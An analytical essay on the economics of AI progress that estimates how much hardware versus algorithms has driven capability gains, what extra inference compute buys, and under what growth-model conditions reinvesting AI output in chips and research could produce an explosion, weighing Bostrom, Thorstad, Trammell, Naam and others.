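The researchers estimated computing power from national statistics on investment in computers, the price of computing and the rate at which machines wear out. They counted computer scientists and systems analysts as workers. They tried several measures of output: AI papers, AI patents, chess ratings, two standard benchmarks, and their own index of thousands of machine learning tests.

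On this account, Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, has been the main driver of AI progress. Computing power that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade. With an elasticity of 0.2, that growth would double the number of papers and patents (32^0.2 = 2), and they did double about every ten years. Hardware could therefore matter most despite its low elasticity, because it grew so much faster than the workforce.

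However, the elasticity of 0.2 is inferred from what American research organisations pay their staff, not from data on AI. Staff receive about 80 percent of the value these organisations add, and in a competitive market with constant returns to all inputs together, the remaining 20 percent would equal the elasticity of capital. So the study largely assumes how much hardware matters and then checks whether the resulting curve fits. The fit looks good, especially for patents, but steadily rising series tend to fit one another whatever the cause. The study's index of machine learning tests also doubled about every three years, far faster than the number of papers did. The study suggests that AI's share of all computing has grown, but its calculation holds that share constant. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3 percent of American investment in computers in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022.

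They also see support for their model in the similarity between 0.2 and the exponents of scaling laws. This support is weak, because 0.2 concerns papers and patents while the exponents concern prediction error, and a change of unit would change either number.

Whitfill and colleagues worked with METR's task lengths instead. They assumed that task length depends on effective compute, so its growth rate is

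growth of task length = elasticity × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

They knew roughly how fast task length and training compute had grown, and estimated the elasticity from the two model families. They then solved for the efficiency gain, which came to about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, a rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, effective compute grew about 14-fold. Raising 14 to the power of the elasticity, 0.45, gives tasks about 3.3 times longer each year. That is a doubling every seven months, which matches METR's trend for 2019 to 2025. Hardware and software would then have contributed about equally.

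These estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the efficiency gain runs from about 2 to 37 times a year, and hardware's share could be from about 30 to 70 percent. The elasticity was estimated from only two model families, and task length rose less steeply among the largest models.

Whitfill and colleagues also argue that software progress depends on hardware. In their model, algorithms improve only as fast as the compute for experiments allows, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of task length. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, this delays AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. But they assumed this link between compute and algorithms and didn't test it with their data. They also relied on steady growth in task length, while Tadepalli gives a doubling time of four to seven months, depending on the period.

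Ho and colleagues found a similar split using a different method. Scores at the frontier rose by 0.55 points a year, and they estimate that better algorithms would have added about 0.3 of those points even with no growth in training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score falls sixfold each year. Their range for that figure is from 1 to 50 times, mainly because the estimated benefit of compute differs across the three Llama families. By their average estimate, hardware alone would have had to grow about 500-fold to raise GPT-4's score to GPT-5's. The figure is about 190-fold using the Llama family in which compute helps most, and about 6,300-fold using the one in which it helps least. The agreement with Whitfill and colleagues is also weaker evidence than it seems, since both studies rely on Llama 3.1.

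The public version of this scale, Epoch AI's capabilities index, uses larger numbers. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the frontier's rise at about 14 points a year since September 2024. That rise combines the effects of better algorithms, bigger training runs and more computing per answer, so it doesn't measure the return to hardware alone. Neither does the acceleration that Ho and colleagues found around April 2024, when the yearly gain on their scale rose from 0.35 to 0.69 points, because new methods and more hardware arrived together. Developers introduced reasoning models later that year, and OpenAI increased the compute for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, according to Khatri and colleagues. The acceleration is also uncertain, because the same method detected one in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none.

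### Software gains that need hardware

Dividing progress into a hardware part and a software part assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. They started from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, all the innovations they tested together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

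They then trained models of several sizes to see how the savings changed. The savings changed most with the switch from LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one word at a time, to transformers. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy error target and 29-fold at a harder one, and it kept growing because the transformer's error fell with a larger exponent. Even a small difference in exponents has a large effect in large training runs. If an old method has an exponent of 0.06 and a new one 0.09, the saving grows with the cube root of compute, so a tenfold saving becomes a hundredfold saving in a run a thousand times larger.

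Extrapolating to the typical training run of 2023 suggests that the switch to transformers cut the computing power needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling and smaller innovations brought the total reduction to a factor of 3,360. Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, whose benefits depend on scale, made up 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. For training runs of 10^16 operations, a tiny amount today, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved over a decade.

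The study extrapolates a long way from models with at most 30 million parameters, and its result is sensitive to the exponent for LSTMs, which few people have tried to optimise at scale. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023. The evidence for scale dependence comes from just two innovations, and a modern transformer had nearly the same exponent as one without the improvements made since 2017. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used data on hundreds of historical models, judged changes in exponents to be negligible. But compute and algorithms improved together over that period, so controlled experiments are better suited to finding such changes, if their results hold for large models.

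Even if they do, chips alone did not produce the progress that earlier studies credit to software, since an LSTM on the same chips would have done much worse. The gain required both the chips and the software, and there is no unique way to divide it between them. The measured rate of software progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of ever larger modern models gains 63 percent a year in efficiency when measured against an LSTM, but nothing when measured against an ordinary transformer.

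This matters for forecasts in which AI rapidly improves algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then add little capability until the developer had built up its hardware. The paper treats it as conclusively shown that past algorithmic progress helped more at large scales, which seems too confident given how small the models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments were.

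Scale dependence would also give developers with more hardware an advantage in finding new methods. An innovation that helps only in large runs may look useless or even harmful in a small test. A developer that can afford only small tests might discard it, while a richer one could try it at full scale and keep it.

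## What does more hardware buy once a system has been trained?

A trained model is a file, so a developer can run it on as many chips as the developer can get. Extra chips can run more copies on separate jobs, let one copy reason for longer about a hard question, or put many copies to work on one project. Output grows in proportion to the number of chips when the copies do separate jobs, but usually more slowly with longer reasoning or shared projects. A bigger budget can also pay for a better model, so overall output may grow faster than spending.

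### More copies

The number of copies of a trained system that can run at once grows in proportion to the number of chips. The amount of work they do also grows in proportion, provided there are enough separate jobs of the same kind.

The number of workers could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI can do expert-level AI research. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate divides the text that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the text that a day of research takes, both in tokens (words or pieces of words):

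10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million researchers because a researcher-day might take ten times more or fewer tokens than the 500,000 assumed. The calculation uses all the compute OpenAI has for running models, leaving none for customers. It also assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. The 500,000 figure comes from a test in which models worked on AI research tasks for up to eight hours, and a system that matched an expert might need far more. At 50 million tokens a day, the same chips would run only 200,000 researchers. According to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, developers that improve performance by using more compute to run their models may have to serve fewer copies at once.

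Chan and colleagues took their method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of the uncertainty is about what counts as a worker. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI generated about 19 trillion tokens a day, which equals the output of 80 million workers if a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000 workers. The 7 million estimate covers only the tasks that AI can already do.

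### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a developer can use more compute on a single question. OpenAI published a chart showing how its model o1's score on a mathematics competition rose with the compute used to answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* estimates from the chart that about 100 times as much compute raised the score from around 20 to around 80 percent. That is an elasticity of about 0.3 if output is measured by the success rate, or 0.6 if it is measured by the odds of success. Both elasticities are rough because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis.

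Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared the scores of many models with the number of tokens they used. In every half-year of releases he examined, scores rose by less with each additional token and eventually stopped rising. On most tests, newer models could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. But his curves mostly compare different models, so they don't show what happens when one model uses more tokens.

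Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a cleaner comparison, because each has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. The larger model was trained with about nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller model. On another test, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that better-trained models benefit more from long reasoning when tasks are hard.

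A developer can also generate many answers and keep the best one, if it can tell which one that is. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model of this, in which generating extra answers is a better use of compute than extra training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, found that a developer can usefully increase the compute used to run a system by up to a million times if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs. They put the limit at about 28 times when checking takes a lot of resources.

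### Many copies on one project

Copies that share a project often have to wait for one another. Suppose one copy needs 100 days to finish a project, and 10 of those days are spent on steps that must happen in order. Ten copies finish in 10 + 90 ÷ 10 = 19 days, about five times as fast. A hundred copies take 10.9 days, and no number of copies can finish in less than 10 days.

Copies also duplicate each other's work, which research equations represent with an exponent on labour. A test on open mathematics problems gives an idea of how much this matters. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five AI models got one attempt at each problem, and each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours. Solutions had to be proofs or disproofs in Lean, a language in which a computer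 can check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts Astra solved five of the problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. If the first run used its full budget of 68 × $300 = $20,400, the implied elasticity of solutions with respect to spending is

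log(5 ÷ 2) ÷ log(220,000 ÷ 20,400) ≈ 0.39

The first two solutions cost about $10,000 each once the failures are included, and the next three about $67,000 each.

Part of the money went on solving the same problems more than once. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports 14 successful attempts on five problems. Six of the 14 disproved the same conjecture, using what appear to be three distinct arguments. All 172 attempts on 56 other problems failed.

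This was not a controlled experiment, because Epoch AI varied the budgets and the setup and tried some problems more often than others. The counts are also very small. The elasticity would be 0.68 if the first run had produced one solution instead of two, and 0.21 if it had produced three.

The first run also cost more than planned. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its spending at the prices of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that failed at the $300 limit had actually cost $545–572. With the extra money, Astra solved a third problem for $405, but they left that solution out of the score. Counting it and the true cost of roughly $37,000 gives an elasticity of about 0.29.

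An older result in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* is similar. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight different problems across both, so doubling the attempts gave an elasticity of about 0.4. The numbers are again very small, and the two runs used different setups.

These returns are low partly because the list of problems was fixed. With ten times as many problems of similar difficulty, ten times the money would probably have bought about ten times as many solutions. The money may also be better spent on something other than more attempts by the same model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Another approach could therefore solve some of the problems that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve.

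### Training once and running many copies

So far the model has stayed the same. A developer with more compute can also train a better one, and it pays for that training only once, however many copies it runs. A company that doubles its human workforce has to train every new employee. Epoch AI argues that AI therefore has increasing returns to compute. If T is the compute for training and I the compute for running the model, the argument goes like this:

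1. With a given model, output is proportional to I, because twice as many copies do twice as much.
2. Training and running compute can replace each other. If a developer divides T by some factor x, it can keep output the same by multiplying I by x^c.
3. Let x equal T, so that the developer trades away all but one unit of training compute. It then needs I × T^c units of running compute for the same output. By step 1, output is proportional to that amount:

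output ∝ I × T^c

4. Twice the chips double both T and I, so output rises by a factor of 2^(1+c).

Epoch AI thinks c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling the hardware would then quadruple output, an elasticity of 2. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ operations for training and the same for running the model, and its compute budget then doubles. If it uses all the extra compute to run more copies, it gets three times as many copies and three times the output. If it doubles the compute for both training and running, it gets twice as many copies of a model that is twice as productive, and so four times the output.

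Any c above zero gives increasing returns, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value. The estimate of 1 is a simplification. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that saving a factor of ten on one kind of compute usually costs somewhat more than a factor of ten on the other, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* ignores the "somewhat more". The value also depends on the technique:

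| Exchange at equal performance | Basis | Implied c | Effect on output of doubling the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times the training, a fifth of the running | Villalobos and Atkinson, a smaller model with more data | 0.58 | 3 times |
| 10 times the training, a tenth of the running | Epoch AI's simplification | 1 | 4 times |
| A tenth of the training, 28 times the running | Villalobos and Atkinson, many answers with expensive checking | 1.45 | 5.5 times |
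| A thousandth of the training, a million times the running | Villalobos and Atkinson, many answers with cheap checking | 2 | 8 times |

Ruiloba Portilla tested the trade-off between training and running compute on newer models and found that using a tenth of the training compute requires about 25 times as much running compute, which implies a c of 1.4. But in his example, the less trained model needed 1.6 million tokens, only about 14 times the 111,300 that the other model needed, which implies a c of about 1.16.

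The values above 1 may be too high for this argument, because they come from using less compute for training and more for running the model. Epoch AI's argument needs the reverse, and a model that already answers in one attempt can't use fewer attempts. Its developer can still train a smaller model on more data, as in the first row of the table, but many developers already do this to some extent. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by about 42 percent a year relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives another reason to train smaller models, which is that they leave compute for more attempts. The best way to train therefore depends on how many attempts the developer has compute for. For models that answer briefly, c may thus be closer to 0.6 than to 1. Running compute can fall further for reasoning models, because better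 training can shorten their reasoning.

The trade-off between training and running compute also holds only over a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI replies that a developer that doubles both keeps the same ratio between them, so the trade-off only has to hold near that ratio. It accepts that the increasing returns must eventually end. For any given task, more training eventually stops helping, and extra chips then only let the developer run more copies.

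The two open models also give reason to doubt that a single value of c can describe the exchange, since a better-trained model may gain five times as much from each token on one test and less on another. Some hard tasks may require a strong model, however many copies of a weak one are run. Epoch AI's formula would then be wrong for those tasks, but a bigger budget might be worth even more, because it would buy abilities that a smaller one couldn't.

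### When another copy is worth less

Epoch AI's argument depends on stable prices. Suppose doubling the hardware quadruples output, but the developer has to halve its price to sell all of that output. Revenue then only doubles, so returns are constant when measured in money. If the price has to fall by 60 percent, revenue rises by a factor of only 1.6, and returns are diminishing. A small developer may not have to cut its price as much, because it can take customers from its rivals.

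Demand for work that AI can do probably won't run out soon. The world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than the 7 million digital workers in Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also estimates that an hour's debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 does.

Land and energy set more distant limits. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) concludes that the world economy could grow at least a hundredfold before running out of either, because the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and cities cover only 1.5 percent of habitable land. Factories and other capital may be a tighter constraint. Growth of 30 percent a year, the paper's threshold for explosive growth, would be about twice China's fastest growth in a single year. Erdil and Besiroglu still think such shortages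 are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. A single developer can run short much earlier, because it has to wait for power connections and chips.

Tasks that AI can't do may matter more. If f is the share of such tasks, Erdil and Besiroglu show that even unlimited AI labour on all the other tasks can raise output at most by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

The parameter ρ is negative, and it is lower when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. With f = 0.1, the limit is 100 times today's output if ρ = −1 and about 32 times if ρ = −2.

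The value of extra copies falls well before output reaches the limit. Suppose f = 0.1 and ρ = −1. If everyone moves to the tasks that AI can't do, and AI supplies N times today's total human labour for the rest, output is 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.81 ÷ N) times today's. Doubling N from 10 to 20 then raises output by 80 percent, from 100 to 200 by 29 percent, and from 1,000 to 2,000 by 4 percent.

Supervision may be one of the tasks left to people. The investor Tunguz calculates from OpenAI's figures that a 40-fold rise in compute spending brought only three times as many hours of work. He also notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human help. His calculation is rough and relies on one company's data, and some of the spending may have improved the work instead of adding hours.

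Extra copies could lose most of their value quite early in a research company. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier developers employ around 10,000 people in total, so 7 million digital workers would be 700 times as many. If people still had to do a tenth of the research tasks, with ρ = −1 as before, doubling the copies to 14 million would raise output by only about 5 percent.

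## When does reinvested capability turn into an explosion?

A developer that spends its AI income on more chips has a stock that feeds its own growth. The simplest model has one stock, x, and one equation:

dx/dt = k × x^p

The term dx/dt is the speed at which the stock grows, in units per year, and k is a constant that scales this speed. The exponent p is an elasticity, so a stock that is 1 percent larger adds about p percent more units per year. If x is hardware and the developer always reinvests the same share of its income, p is the returns to hardware, measured in new hardware.

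The solution, starting from a stock of x₀, is

x(t) = (x₀^(1 − p) + (1 − p) × k × t)^(1 ÷ (1 − p))

or, if p is exactly 1, x(t) = x₀ × e^(kt). The percentage growth rate is k × x^(p − 1), so the outcome depends on whether p is below or above 1:

- If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as the stock grows. Growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If p is 1, the growth rate stays at k, which is ordinary exponential growth.
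- If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with the stock, and x reaches infinity after 1 ÷ ((p − 1) × k × x₀^(p − 1)) years.

The table shows a stock that starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of 50 percent a year.

| p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 months | 28 months | 40 months |
| 1 | 17 months | 17 months | 17 months |
| 1.5 | 14 months | 10 months | 7 months |

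With p = 1.5, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something the equation leaves out must slow the growth before then.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones call it a Type II growth explosion when output becomes infinite by a finite date. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate also rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date.

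Constant returns to hardware do not by themselves produce either type of explosion. Doubling the chips doubles the number of new chips they bring in, so the stock keeps doubling at the same pace. A 2018 blog post by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, points out that a savings account paying 1 percent interest also grows exponentially, though nobody calls that a wealth explosion.

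Constant returns are enough, however, if technology also improves. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, machines do all the work of producing goods, so output is proportional to capital, and technology improves at a steady rate g for reasons outside the model. Output then grows at the rate g + s × A, where A is the level of technology and s is the share of output that goes into new capital. This is a Type I explosion, because the growth rate keeps rising as technology improves. If technology improves by 10 percent a year and reinvestment initially adds another 20 percent, output grows by 30 percent a year at first, by 50 percent seven years later, when technology has doubled, and by 90 percent after another seven years.

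### Hardware and software together

In AI, technology doesn't improve entirely from outside, because AI systems increasingly do the research. A model of this needs two stocks, hardware H and software efficiency A:

dH/dt = s × A^a × H^e

dA/dt = d × (A × H)^m × A^(1 − b)

The first equation describes reinvestment and the second describes research. The product A × H is effective compute, which does all the research in this model. The constants s and d only set the pace, and the four exponents have these meanings:

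- e is the returns to hardware, again with new hardware as the output.
- a is the effect of better software on the same output.
- m reflects duplicated research. If m is 1, twice the research effort makes software improve twice as fast. If m is 0.5, it makes it improve only 41 percent faster.
- b is how much harder ideas become to find. If b is 0, the same research effort yields the same percentage improvement every year. If b is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves that percentage.

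If e is below 1 and m is below b, neither stock can explode while the other is fixed. Hardware follows the one-stock law with p = e when software is fixed, and software follows it with p = 1 + m − b when hardware is fixed. Both values of p are below 1.

They may still explode together. The percentage growth rates are

growth of H = s × A^a ÷ H^(1 − e)

growth of A = d × H^m ÷ A^(b − m)

More hardware lowers its own growth rate, and better software raises it. If A rises by 1 percent, H can therefore rise by a ÷ (1 − e) percent before its growth rate is back where it started. Likewise, 1 percent more hardware leaves room for m ÷ (b − m) percent more software. A full round from software to hardware and back multiplies the original 1 percent by

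(a ÷ (1 − e)) × (m ÷ (b − m))

If this number is above 1, every round is bigger than the last. Growth therefore explodes only if

a × m > (b − m) × (1 − e)

Aghion and two colleagues published this condition in 2019 with different symbols, but the economist Phil Trammell found an error in their proof and supplied a correct one. One of those colleagues, Chad Jones, gives a shorter proof in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026) and credits it to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

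One can also get the result by dividing one equation by the other. This shows that, in the long run, hardware grows in proportion to a fixed power of software efficiency. Software then follows the one-stock law with

p = 1 + (a × m − (b − m) × (1 − e)) ÷ (1 + m − e)

So when the condition holds, p is above 1 and the explosion is of Type II.

If m = 0.5, b = 1 and a = 0.5, the left side of the condition is 0.25. With e = 0.8, the right side is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so growth explodes. With e = 0.4, the right side is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it doesn't. The last two columns assume that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year and that hardware is already on its long-run path.

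| e | Right side | p for software | Tenth doubling takes | Reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 16 months | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 12 months | Never |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 3 months | 7.2 years |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 16 days | 3.4 years |

At e = 1 the right side is zero, so any positive a and m are enough. Hardware would grow exponentially even if the software never changed, and every improvement in software raises that growth rate.

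It would be hard to tell e = 0.4 from e = 0.5 for years, because the first few doublings of software efficiency would look similar. Efficiency would grow a thousandfold in about 12 years at e = 0.4, compared with 10 years at e = 0.5.

The condition becomes simpler if better software merely makes chips go further, so that output depends only on effective compute. Then a equals e, and growth explodes if

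e + m ÷ b > 1

The ratio m ÷ b corresponds to r, the returns to research effort. Whether software could explode on a fixed stock of chips depends on the measured values of r. A developer with e = 0.6 and r = 0.6 has diminishing returns in both hardware and research, but the two together are enough for an explosion. Evidence of diminishing returns in one therefore doesn't rule out an explosion.

### What the example leaves out

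The exponents in this example are illustrations, not estimates, and the two equations omit a lot.

They include no human labour. Aghion and colleagues do include workers, and interpret exponents like e and m as the shares of production and research tasks that are automated. With half of each kind of task automated and b = 1, growth explodes if a is above 0.5, so complete automation isn't necessary. But this assumes that machines can make up fairly easily for a shortage of people. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another (a negative ρ, in the notation used earlier for tasks that AI can't do), labour limits growth, which explodes only once machines can do every task.

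But the share of automated tasks can rise over time. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the condition to many research sectors where progress in one speeds up progress in the others. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Growth also depends on which tasks AI automates. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could then build more machines, while automating research alone might not. In the two equations, automating production moves e towards 1, where almost any improvement in software is enough for an explosion.

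Chips also wear out and go out of date. Jones's document shows that this doesn't change the condition when e is below 1, because strong enough feedback eventually outgrows any fixed rate of loss, but it can matter at e = 1. If the developer loses chips faster than it can replace them, its stock may dwindle before the software has improved enough to reverse the decline.

In the equations, income becomes working chips at once, although a very large order can take years to arrive. Every exponent also stays the same at every scale, which physical limits make unlikely. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants, which are subject to the laws of thermodynamics, have improved only modestly. If an economy needs both, the one that improves more slowly eventually limits growth. Economic growth has not accelerated despite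 the gains in computing.

A constant m is also doubtful because it implies that enough researchers could make software improve at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one change before planning the next. At any time there is a limit to how much research effort a project can use, and only better tools and coordination raise it. If this limit rises as fast as the research effort, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it rises more slowly than the effort but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises more slowly than the technology, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

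Trammell thinks an explosion is still likely after automation. He argues that past data can't settle this because there were usually too few human researchers to reach the point where adding more stops helping. He suggests looking for that point by giving the same research problem to growing numbers of AI agents.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

These equations quantify an older argument. In his 2013 work on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, Eliezer Yudkowsky in effect asked how large p is. Aghion and colleagues cite that work as one of the mathematical treatments of growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

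The philosopher Nick Bostrom split the question in two in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Once the AI does most of the work on itself, optimisation power may grow in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, p is then 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1 ÷ I, p is 2 and growth explodes. If it rises in proportion to I, p is 0 and growth is linear.

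Bostrom's worked example assumes the falling kind. AI capability doubles every 18 months while human effort stays constant, and then the AI starts to contribute. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports the result: intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. One gets these figures by assuming that the AI at first contributes as much effort as all the people working on it:

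dI/dt = k × (1 + I) × I

Here I starts at 1, the 1 in the brackets is the constant human effort, and k is ln 2 ÷ 18 per month. Almost all the growth comes in the last few weeks. This result depends mostly on the assumption about recalcitrance, because with constant recalcitrance the same AI would never grow faster than exponentially.

### Does the evidence support such growth?

Thorstad argues that reinvested capability won't turn into an explosion, in which AI keeps improving itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs far better evidence than its defenders offer. Fast growth often levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 model projected that the world's population would reach infinity in 2026. He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow AI research, and ideas to become harder to find.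 In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one.

The best reply is that growth can explode even as ideas get harder to find. The exponent b already accounts for this, and the question is whether the feedback outweighs it. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that it did for most of history. More ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. World economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3 percent. Around 1880, richer families began to have fewer children, which broke the loop, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady since 1900. AI could restore the loop if extra output paid for more AI systems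 that do research. Davidson finds explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain", partly because the figures for early history are poor.

Thorstad's strongest evidence against Bostrom concerns Moore's law. Bostrom took its steady doublings as a sign of falling recalcitrance, assuming that research effort was roughly constant. But according to a study Thorstad cites, the research effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so he concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

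That doesn't follow from Bostrom's definition, which counts effort per unit gained, not per doubling. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they rose about 3 million-fold over the period, and so did the number of transistors added each year. Effort rose only 18-fold, so effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If AI running on the better chips had raised research effort by more than 14 percent with each doubling, the doublings would have sped up.

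So the corrected figures are compatible with an explosion, at least for chips during those decades. They don't show that the trend can last, and Thorstad notes that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade.

He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. Princeton CITP makes the same point about chess, where ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over thirty years while both computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If AI design follows the same pattern, so that its speed grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence grows over time T roughly as T × log T, which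 is barely faster than linear growth.

But when Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, rise in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither points nor odds measure research output, the quantity the equations use. By the calculation above, doubling chip capability needs to raise research output by only about 14 percent for the doublings to speed up, so they could speed up even if returns diminish sharply.

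### Where would the hardware and data come from?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines how much a program can improve by rewriting itself. He treats intelligence as the ability to predict, and prediction as a calculation in which a system starts with some expectations and updates them on data. A program can make this calculation more accurate and faster, but only up to perfect accuracy and the speed of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting expectations without new data. Improvement beyond these limits must therefore come from more hardware and data, which lie outside the program and may become harder to acquire. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving further, rises in step with intelligence, growth approaches a straight line. Benthall accepts that this argument isn't decisive.

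Benthall's argument is strongest against a program confined to a single computer. A developer can buy hardware with what its AI earns, which is the process the equation for H describes. It can also use spare compute to generate some kinds of training data. We also can't tell from Benthall's limits how near they are. Even the lower estimates of past algorithmic progress imply that the compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of thousands from 2012 to 2023, and people achieved this without coming close to a perfect calculation.

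The difficulty of acquiring things still lowers e and adds delays. If a developer has to wait four years for a chip factory, its hardware can't double every few months, however good its software is. Benthall's objection is therefore a strong argument against an explosion within days, but a much weaker one against an explosion that takes several years.

### What if difficulty rises faster than intelligence?

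The writer Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of designing a mind rises faster than the designer's intelligence. If difficulty grows with the square of the new mind's intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team (the square root of 2), or 70 percent as intelligent as itself. In a later post, he presented a reader's spreadsheet in which there was no runaway in almost any case where difficulty rose more than proportionally with intelligence.

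The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the 70 percent figure can't be right, because the AI could copy itself and get a successor that is 100 percent as intelligent. The second post also assumes a fixed amount of computation, when an AI or its developer could acquire more. And an AI doesn't need exact solutions to hard problems. Finding the shortest route through many cities gets dramatically harder as cities are added, yet researchers have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible.

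In the two-stock model, reinvesting in hardware can turn steady growth into an explosion. If reaching intelligence A takes effort proportional to A², and the AI supplies effort in proportion to A × H, then m = 1 and b = 2. On a fixed stock of chips, intelligence grows linearly, so Naam is right that there is no explosion in that case, though growth doesn't stop either. If the developer reinvests in hardware, growth explodes when a + e > 1. With a = 0.5, this happens when e is 0.8 but not when it is 0.4, as in the earlier example.

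The reply is weaker if difficulty rises exponentially, which Naam considers quite possible. Each extra unit of intelligence then multiplies the effort required, and if e is below 1, buying more hardware can't produce an explosion unless the value of intelligence also rises exponentially.

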